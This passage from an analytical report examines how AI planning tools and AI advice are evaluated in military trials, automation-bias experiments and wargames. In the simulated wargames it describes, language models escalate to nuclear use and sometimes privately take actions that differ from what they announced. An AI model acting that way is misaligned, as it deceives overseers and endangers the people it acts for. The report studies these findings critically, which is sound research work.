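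The comparison is between the best of several tools and people in general. The highest score overstates how good that tool is, even when all the tools are equally good, because the top scorer has usually been lucky.

Suppose six tools each produce a viable plan 70 per cent of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. A typical tool will produce 14 viable plans, but by chance some will produce 12 and others 16 or 17. The highest of the six scores will average about 82 per cent and will reach 85 per cent or more about half the time. If the judges then scored 20 new plans from the top-scoring tool, they should expect 70 per cent to be viable.

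The same thing would happen with people. If six crews each had a true rate of 48 per cent, the best crew's score on 20 plans would average about 62 per cent, but nobody would report that score as the human result.

Luck can't explain the whole gap in DASH 3, because the best of the six tools would almost never have scored 97 per cent if all six had been no better than the people. The best tool was probably much better than the battle managers at these problems, but its true rate may be lower than 97 per cent. The difference depends on how the other tools did and how many plans the judges scored, and it shrinks as the number of plans grows. The Air Force has published neither the other tools' results nor the number of plans.

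The best tool is still worth studying because an air force can install it in every headquarters but can't send its best crew to all of them. The air force only needs to choose the best tool on one set of problems and report its score on another.

Two further details make the headline figures hard to interpret. The official account says the tools were "up to 90% faster", but that is the fastest case and may not refer to the tool that scored 97 per cent. The 48 per cent figure is the share of all human plans that were viable, but a crew needs only one viable plan. If a crew offered three plans for each problem, as in Claude's account of DASH 2, and each had an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, at least one would be viable 86 per cent of the time. One person's plans for the same problem probably share some mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, and the crew would still have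 to pick a viable plan.

The published accounts don't explain who judged the plans either, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

### Who checks the plans

Air Force officials answer worries about bad plans by promising that a person will make the final decision. DASH 3 gives some reason to doubt how much this will help, because the people who would check the plans produced viable plans of their own less than half the time on the same problems.

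Recognising a bad plan may be much easier than writing a good one in a hurry, so the figure doesn't prove that they would be poor reviewers. But they would often have to review plans outside their expertise. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that if he needed to investigate something, he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued tools that suggest such options, and said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. Because he is unfamiliar with satellites, the suggestion is useful to him, but it is also harder for him to notice when it is wrong.

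Suppose a tool offers ten plans, seven of them viable. A battle manager who picks one at random will choose a viable plan 70 per cent of the time. If she discards two of the three bad plans and picks at random from the rest, her chance rises to seven in eight, or 88 per cent. If the bad plans look attractive because they use fewer aircraft, she may do worse than random with the same tool.

The organisers could measure this skill without planting mistakes by asking battle managers which of the existing machine-made plans they would approve. There are already thousands of these plans, and judges have scored at least some of them.

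### Three tools in a row

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three decisions from the earlier sprints in one event called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the last added the supporting forces the plan needed. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation used three tools built by different teams. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Space Force members took part alongside Air Force battle managers.

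Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the plan, only 73 per cent of the plans will be sound. If each tool were as good as the best one in DASH 3, the figure would be 91 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because a later tool or a battle manager might catch an earlier mistake, but testers can find it only by scoring the finished plans.

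The best-known result of MASH is an estimate by one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and that with the tool it completed five or six. Henley quotes him in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* and also reports that the volume and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week. By then the programmers had improved the tools, but the battle managers had also had a week to get used to the problems and the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was ongoing and that early trends resembled the previous results.

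All the companies' tools at the event used the same screen layout, which would suit a proper comparison. If crews did better with one company's tool than with another's, the layout could not be the cause.

But the Air Force had asked the participants, as expert evaluators, to look for flaws in the software while its makers sat directly behind them. People told to find faults are likely to check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift, so even a good record of catching mistakes at MASH might not carry over to routine use.

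The next sprint came closer to testing teams. It apparently took place in July 2026, since the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), a captioned photograph, shows specialists analysing the participants' workload on 22 July. A Space Force officer led the crew. Henley reports in the official account from September, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that the organisers recorded runs with and without the companies' tools, and that software scored each run in real time. The account does not include the scores.

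The organisers showed these measurements to the companies and the battle managers straight away. This helps programmers improve a tool quickly, but it can distort a comparison, because a crew that has just seen how it scored without the tool may try harder in the next run.

Ohlund said the problems are also becoming more ambiguous, with no perfect answer. This makes the simulation more like real command, but a count of "viable" plans will be less informative. If one feasible plan risks a tanker aircraft and another risks losing the target, the judges need to agree beforehand how to weigh those risks.

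### What the Air Force has published about teams

| Event | People without tools | Tools alone | People with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | A baseline, without absolute figures | More than twice as many responses and three times as many valid solutions as people; similar error rate | Average decision time a seventh of the baseline |
| DASH 2 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Recommendations in under ten seconds; 30 times more options; accuracy "on par" with people | No figures |
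| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | No figures |
| MASH | One task in 50 to 60 minutes, by one participant's estimate | No figures | Five or six tasks in about the same time, by the same estimate |
| July 2026 sprint | No figures | No figures | No figures |

No published result from the series compares people using the tools with both people alone and the tools alone. The only measured result for teams is the seven-fold gain in speed in DASH 1. Although the series has shown what the tools can do, it has not yet shown whether teams make better decisions with them.

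The Department of War says the final demonstrations in the Air Force's DASH 2 measured the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without the tools. But the figures in its account are for the software alone, which suggests that either the results for people using the tools were less striking or the software's output was easier to count.

According to the same account, the 711th Human Performance Wing, the part of the Air Force Research Laboratory that studies people at work, collected data on performance, workload and teamwork. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the July 2026 sprint, said afterward that a well-designed human-machine team can free up a battle manager's mental resources. Neither statement included numbers, and the laboratory does not appear to have published a technical paper on any of the sprints.

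A lower workload would also be ambiguous by itself. A battle manager who no longer has to look up fuel and distances may use the time to examine the plan, or may stop examining plans because the plans are usually fine. Researchers would have to measure both workload and the number of bad plans people approved.

The participants' statements are mostly favourable. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said she started out sceptical and came to trust the tools more as she used them. She described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point. This suggests people still had to finish some of the plans, which a viability score doesn't measure. Growing trust is welcome if the tool is reliable, but Nguyen and her colleagues worked with several tools, and the Air Force has published only the best one's score. Mohan, in DASH 2, said the tools sometimes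 gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

The main purpose of the series helps to explain these gaps. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the trials, told DefenseScoop that they help the Air Force work out exactly what software it wants before companies try to sell it something else. Putting programmers next to users suits that purpose, but it is a poor way to measure a finished product because the tool changes from one run to the next and its makers are there to help.

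None of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, Ohlund told Breaking Defense, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Before the Air Force relies on one of these tools, it could stop changing the software and have new crews use it on new problems without the programmers present. The laboratory's software for scoring runs with and without the tools could then do most of the measuring.

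## Randomised experiments on how people use AI advice

Practice may partly explain why the crews got faster in the Air Force's first sprint. In a randomised experiment, researchers deal with this problem by choosing at random who gets the assistant, or who gets it first.

Suppose an intelligence office offers an AI assistant to anyone who wants it, and the people who take it write better assessments. They may have been better analysts to begin with. If the office instead chooses who gets the assistant by lot, the groups with and without it will on average have the same talent and experience, and a statistician can calculate how large a gap luck alone would produce. Random assignment helps show that the assistant caused a difference within the experiment (internal validity), but not whether the effect would hold for other people or settings (external validity). When a study reports several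 comparisons, this benefit applies only to those the experimenters randomised.

### Three groups and some false advice

A test of a human-AI team needs scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, all on the same problems. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, where people do better with the AI than without it, from human-AI synergy, where the team does better than either the people or the AI alone.

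They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which online workers did several tasks with equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The team judging reviews did worse than the AI alone, so people's corrections introduced more errors than they fixed. People were much better at telling when to overrule the AI on birds. Without the middle column, the AI would look more useful for reviews, because it raised people's accuracy by 14 points there and by 9 on birds. An accuracy of 73 per cent is little guide to today's systems, but the experimental design is still useful.

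Even where the law requires a person to make the decision, an organisation should measure the AI alone, because the difference between the AI's score and the team's is how much the person's final say lowers or raises performance.

Some of the advice also has to be wrong. The planted mistakes should preferably be ones the system made in earlier runs, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Deciding how many to plant is harder. If one answer in five is wrong, players may soon become suspicious, and they will then behave differently from people whose assistant errs once in fifty answers. But at one error in fifty, collecting 150 responses to wrong advice takes 7,500 consultations.

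*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A test with many planted mistakes may therefore make people look more careful than they would be with a good assistant.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose planners choose the right option 60 per cent of the time, and an office wants to know whether an assistant raises this to 75 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that doesn't exist, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. Statisticians call this 80 per cent power. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

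(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)²

or about 150. The first bracket reflects the two risks that the office accepts, and the second reflects how much the scores vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the gain, so small gains are expensive to detect. A rise from 80 to 85 per cent takes about 900 decisions per group. That is bad news for anyone hoping to demonstrate synergy, because a team that beats a good AI may not beat it by much.

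The office would need 300 games if each game produced one joint response, as the CIA's did, and a judge scored that response as right or wrong.

Scoring individual answers requires fewer people, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With 20 answers per person and the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, each group needs 720 answers to match 150 independent decisions, which takes 36 people.

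The office would need fewer people if it randomised each problem instead of each person, so that everybody answers some problems with the assistant and some without. Differences between people then largely cancel out, and 12 people answering 20 problems each would be enough, provided the assistant helps them all about equally. This works for separate problems, but in a continuous game, advice given on Monday affects the situation on Tuesday, so the assistant also influences the problems people answer without it.

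### Nine thousand people and an imaginary AI

The largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security task randomised each problem in this way. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft.

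In eight rounds out of nine, on average, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was described as a human analyst or an AI, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its suggestion was right. There was no real AI, so the experiment shows how people respond to the label, not how good such systems were.

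Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They were most willing to do so for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to do so for an AI than for a human. Calling the AI extensively tested made people less than two percentage points more likely to change their answer, though the sample was large enough to distinguish this effect clearly from chance.

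Horowitz and Kahn found that how often people changed their answers to follow the AI varied with their background in AI, a measure that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with somewhat more switched 25 per cent of the time, and those with the most switched 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while a lot makes them more discerning.

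That explanation is plausible, but nobody randomised people's background. Those who knew a lot about AI probably differed from the rest in other ways, and only 25 people in the sample answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

A change of answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias either. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. People who are more or less guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser who has supposedly been trained for the job. The advice was wrong about half the time, but participants had no way of knowing that. To find out whether people trust an adviser too much, researchers have to look separately at what people do when the advice is wrong.

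### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, the counterpart of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it should be followed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its identification.

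Warning people about an AI's mistakes can make them less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. Suppose two groups each judge 200 aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI that is right about 160 of them. One group gets an ordinary briefing, and the other also gets a stern warning about AI mistakes.

| | Ordinary briefing | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
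| Bad advice accepted | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Good advice rejected | 16 of 160 (10%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |
| Final answers correct | 172 of 200 (86%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |

The warning prevents two-thirds of the errors caused by bad advice, yet the group ends up less accurate than the AI alone, which scores 80 per cent. It prevents eight errors from accepting bad advice but causes 24 from rejecting good advice, so it is still worthwhile if the first kind of error does more than three times as much damage as the second. An organisation that measures only the overall score, or only automation bias, can't make this calculation.

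Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both errors among future officers. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets changed their answer to match it about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

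The paper also reports that both groups rejected good advice at almost the same rate, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials. These figures are probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets who each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would have received about 524 pieces of AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, it counts a cadet who was right and kept her answer when the AI agreed with her as rejecting good advice. The result for bad advice is sounder because it counts only people who switched to a wrong answer.

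The cadets may have done better because of their training, but they weren't randomly assigned to West Point. Cadets got 77 per cent of the aircraft right in practice, and the public got 52 per cent. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and far more people had used a chatbot by 2025. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference.

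The researchers randomised the description of the adviser. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was described as a person or a machine. The young members of the public made almost no distinction between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' response is sensible if the label is true, but it will make them easier to mislead if a supplier exaggerates how well it has tested a system.

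### Better than people, worse than the AI

Most experiments on AI advice are not about war. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and took 370 comparisons from them. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74 per cent of the people without it. But the teams did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Part of that gap may be an artefact of the comparison, because if people and AI are about equally good, choosing whichever happened to score higher slightly overstates the standard to beat, as choosing the best of six tools did in the Air Force trials.

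But an artefact of this kind can't explain the main pattern, which is that teams beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 when the people were better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, improving the AI without improving its users will raise the team's score but widen the gap between the team and the AI. If a tool were as far ahead of the planners as the best one in DASH 3, a crew with the final say might do far better with it than without it, but still make some of its good plans worse.

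Results also varied by task, with teams showing an average loss when they chose from a fixed set of options and a small average gain, which could have been due to chance, in tasks such as writing or making images. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved fixed options. Drafting a course of action is closer to writing than to choosing, so the average loss may not apply to planners who use a language model to write a first draft.

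These AI systems are now old, but a 2026 update weakens the hope that the loss would disappear with newer ones. Vaccaro and colleagues had found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

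The second figure rests on just 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone.

An unusual weakness of the update is that AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a different AI model check more. They describe their own checks as small and warn that models from different families may make similar errors. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular headquarters.

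In the update, teams did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but designers could try a similar division in a game. The AI could search the reports while an analyst judges what the other side intends, instead of the analyst being asked to approve or reject a complete assessment.

### Learning from results, and from late results

People can hardly learn when to trust an assistant without finding out how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study was one session of 30 problems, without practice or feedback. Only ten papers included feedback on results.

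Teams that received feedback scored 0.12 above the better of the person or the AI working alone, and teams without it scored 0.17 below. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, with teams scoring 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. Without feedback, an explanation may only make an answer more persuasive.

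None of the experiments randomised feedback, so those that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback. Organisers of a wargame could easily test the effect of feedback by telling half the teams after each turn which pieces of advice had been wrong, then checking whether those teams judge the next piece better.

In a real crisis, the results of a decision often come too late to be of much help. A staff may send its reserves north on Monday and lose a port in the south on Thursday, after receiving advice from three different systems in between. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a small version of this problem. They had 30 video-game players command a carrier group, and analysed data from 26. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player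 divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many for attack. Both were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), and neither was a language model.

Each player played six games and saw the final score at the end of each one. Scores depended mainly on when players launched their defenders, and less on when they attacked. Players scored higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending them early and together. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept their defence the same. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser for their bad games.

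The finding is important if it holds, because a commander who blames the wrong system will keep following the faulty one. The evidence is indirect, though, since Parakh and Feigh inferred which system the players blamed from the decisions they changed. Attack and defence drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who delayed the attack may have correctly identified the defence as the problem but picked a poor remedy.

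It is also unclear how much the delay in feedback contributed. Every player got the final score at the same point, so there was no group with immediate feedback for comparison, and both sides' running scores were on the screen throughout. In a follow-up, the researchers could show half the players, after every minute, how much damage each decision had caused or prevented, and then ask everyone which adviser had let them down.

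The lesson for an organisation running a wargame is to record what each adviser recommended, and to ask players for their explanation of a defeat before they hear one in the debriefing.

### Language models in a crisis game

Almost no published experiments randomly assign people in a crisis game to receive advice from a current language model. The nearest examples compare human players with simulated ones. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about Taiwan, played on 23 December 2024, with one National Security Council made up of people and another simulated by AI. The AI council covered nearly every angle in each turn, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications, while the people concentrated on a few large decisions. A single exercise can't show which kind of advice leads to better decisions. The AI's long list may have included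 a contingency plan that everyone else forgot, or it may have drawn attention away from the decision that mattered. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with simulated players in a US–China crisis game, but in separate games.

Peter Rautenbach, who wrote the European Leadership Network's case for experimental wargames, is working on the missing kind of study. According to the network's profile, *Peter Rautenbach*, his doctoral research at the University of Leicester uses such games to examine how AI advice shapes human decisions in nuclear crises. He simplifies the rules of a game so that one thing can vary, such as whether players have AI support, and then runs it dozens or even hundreds of times more often than a traditional game. He does not appear to have published results yet, so his work supports the method but not any particular claim about AI advice.

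Games can reach a useful size. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. Even that isn't many when players decide in groups, because teams of five would give only 116 teams, or 58 in each of two conditions. If each team made one right-or-wrong decision, the experiment would have about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60 to 75 per cent.

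### Cadets, crowdworkers and officers

Few organisations can spare 72 intelligence officers for a day, let alone 580, so researchers often use students or online volunteers instead. Horowitz and Kahn argued that this was reasonable for their aircraft task because they saw no reason for the public to perform differently from the fairly junior personnel who do such work. However, the cadets were misled by wrong advice less than half as often as people of similar age and education, which weakens that argument.

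But the cadets were also students, with an average age of about 23, and none had yet served as an officer. They received a small course bonus for taking part. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with sergeants, other services and officers later in their careers. Experience could help these people notice when the AI is wrong, or make them more reluctant to accept its advice when it is right.

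In the 2026 update from Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. A trial with online volunteers could therefore underestimate how much an assistant would help professionals.

In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos of real colonoscopies, with and without AI advice. They followed the AI more readily when it was right than when it was wrong, though wrong advice still influenced them. With the advice, they did better than either the doctors or the AI alone. These doctors were judging a kind of image they see at work, whereas an officer may face a particular kind of crisis only once in a career, so it is risky to assume that military experts will be equally good at telling when the AI is wrong.

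Volunteers are most useful for comparing designs. If 400 of them catch twice as many false figures when the assistant displays its sources, an office has good reason to try that display with its analysts. It shouldn't assume that its analysts will catch the same share as the volunteers did. Giving a small group of analysts the same problems would at least show whether the two groups perform very differently. If the analysts know the subject much better than the volunteers, they will need harder problems for the test to be fair.

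### What a scored task leaves out

With enough decisions, a randomised experiment can estimate how much an assistant changes people's accuracy and how uncertain that estimate is. The pilot games couldn't do this. Experiments have also shown that people often do better with an AI than without one but worse than the AI would have done alone, which a satisfied player can't report from experience.

They achieve this by making the task very small. A participant in the aircraft experiment looks at one picture for a few seconds, receives a suggestion without asking for it, and chooses between two answers. She can't ask the adviser to explain it. Nobody argues with her, no enemy learns from her choice, and a mistake in one round doesn't make the next harder. A typical session ends after 30 problems, so participants don't receive the months of good advice that could make them complacent.

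The experimenters tell participants that there is a question to answer. In a crisis, staff may have to notice this for themselves, and an assistant can fail them by not alerting them. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could detect errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the system raised no alarm.

A wargame is a good place to test whether people notice information that an AI assistant leaves out. The organisers can give every team a set of reports that includes one about fuel trucks near the border, and randomly choose which teams get an assistant that omits that report from its summary. They then count how many teams in each group find the trucks.

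## Whether AI players behave like people

The experiment with the fuel trucks would need dozens of human teams, which few headquarters can spare. Language models could play instead and finish a thousand games over a weekend, but every difference between how models and people behave would introduce error into the test.

### Experts and simulated experts in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave people and models the same game. The 214 human players, who had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, formed 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, the team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the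 team planned a response in the second move. Over the two moves, teams could say yes or no to 21 actions, from holding fire to calling up civilian reserves.

The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate the same meetings, with one model writing a whole team's discussion and decisions. They ran 80 games for each setup. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

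These counts use a lenient standard for a match. With samples of this size, a model could choose an action in 65 per cent of its games and still count as matching experts who chose it in half of theirs. The counts also give every action equal weight, so firing on a Chinese vessel, which could start a war, matters no more than ordering more domestic intelligence. GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, matched the experts on the fewest actions, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily play more like a person.

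In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. After the misfire, all three favoured expanding arms production more than the experts. Simulated teams also stayed calm less often. Of the human teams that began with de-escalation, about 65 per cent turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The difference between GPT-4 and the human teams could be due to chance.

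When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though those priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

The players' described backgrounds made almost no difference. The prompts included details such as age, gender and professional experience, drawn from a survey of the real players, but changing the mix had no significant effect on any action. Describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" also had no significant effect. In Snow Globe, by contrast, pairs of hawks fought far more often than pairs of doves. The personas in Snow Globe included each leader's aims, and each leader wrote its own plan, whereas in this study one model spoke for six people and chose from a list. Nobody has tried both arrangements in the same game, so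 the reason for the difference is uncertain.

Simulated players also rarely disagreed. They made short statements and kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", even when prompted to reach an agreement through discussion. This is a serious defect in a test of an AI assistant, because a colleague's objection may stop a real team from following bad advice.

When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out a discussion before deciding, their choices became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the human experts. But they also chose more actions in total, which made them less like the experts.

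One result is more encouraging for comparing two versions of a game. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's behaviour. Only China's behaviour changed what the experts did, and the same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A model can therefore sometimes show which change matters even if it gets the rate of each action wrong. However, for accuracy and training, the agreement is that no effect was found, which is more likely with small samples.

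Newer models have replaced all three, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with expert teams for current models. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to write better discussions, but doubted that further training would make the models' strategic preferences predictable.

### Nuclear weapons in games without people

Most research on AI players measures how far models escalate when they play each other, with no human comparison. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. In each run, one model played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

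All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant overall de-escalation afterwards. Nuclear strikes were rare for every model except GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training on human preferences. They made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the scenario without an initial attack, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose them. For GPT-4-Base, the share was about 7 per cent.

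These are early models, and later studies changed too many other things to show whether newer models behave differently. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, builds on the same design but changes the countries, the scenarios, the list of actions and the models.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) kept closer to the original and tested how easily a user could reduce the players' escalation. They used Mistral 7B in the scenario with no initial attack. Asking it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut it by 48 per cent. Each result comes from ten runs.

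A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Elbaum and Panter point out that the game doesn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a government that surrendered at once would get a low score. Their results also make it harder to say how a model "behaves", since changing one setting nearly halved the score.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent models in a much richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them.

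At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. Payne's figures for each model are lower because often only one side used the weapons. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Human players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 Cold War games that Reid Pauly studied, though those games had different scenarios and rules.

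The 95 per cent figure may include games that involved only a threat. Tactical use begins at 450 points on Payne's scale, but a threat of a strategic strike ranks higher, at 850, and he may have counted every action above 450 as tactical use. The game also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and this led to two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war.

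Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. This finding doesn't depend on where the nuclear line falls.

Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its appearances in open-ended games and all of its appearances in games with a deadline. A test that used only open-ended games would have made it look cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports that the scenarios were extreme, often with a regime facing a first strike or annihilation, and that Payne didn't use the companies' top models.

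In some ways these players resembled human strategists. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Models discussed credibility, bluffing and the risk that each side would misread the other. But those ideas come from well-known books on nuclear strategy, which the models have probably seen in training, so a model could talk like a strategist without acting as a president would.

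### Training data or the goal of the game

Designers can fix escalation by AI players if it results from how researchers set up the game, but escalation that results from what the players learned in training will occur in any game.

Panda and Reddie favour training data as the explanation for why Payne's players didn't make concessions. They argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear war early or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues had already suggested something similar as a hypothesis that still needed testing. The Decoder reported that Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors,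 admitted to Politico that researchers don't really know why models seem to understand escalation better than de-escalation.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the goals given to AI players lead them to use nuclear weapons. In their simulated border dispute, the players used nuclear weapons only in the version that gave one country an explicit goal. In the two peaceful versions, the players set their own agendas, although the first still included nuclear demonstrations.

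Other studies offer some support for this view. Even the supposedly neutral scenario in Rivera and colleagues' study gave the countries conflicting aims, and some of them wanted to overturn the existing order. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when there was a deadline than when play was open-ended. Its training was the same in both cases, so training alone can't explain the difference.

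A few runs can't show whether the explicit goal changes the rate of nuclear use. If League and Dawson ran each version three times, three peaceful games without the goal would be compatible with a true rate of nuclear use as high as 63 per cent. Even if all three games with the goal went nuclear, a split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between League and Dawson's peaceful games and Payne's 20 nuclear games out of 21, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Payne's players had specified goals and a menu of moves, while League and Dawson's first players chose their own goals and wrote their moves freely.

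League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate these two differences. It would use a single scenario and one fixed version of a model, and would vary the goals and the format of the moves independently. Existing studies fill the four combinations unevenly:

| | Players choose their own goals | The game sets the goals |
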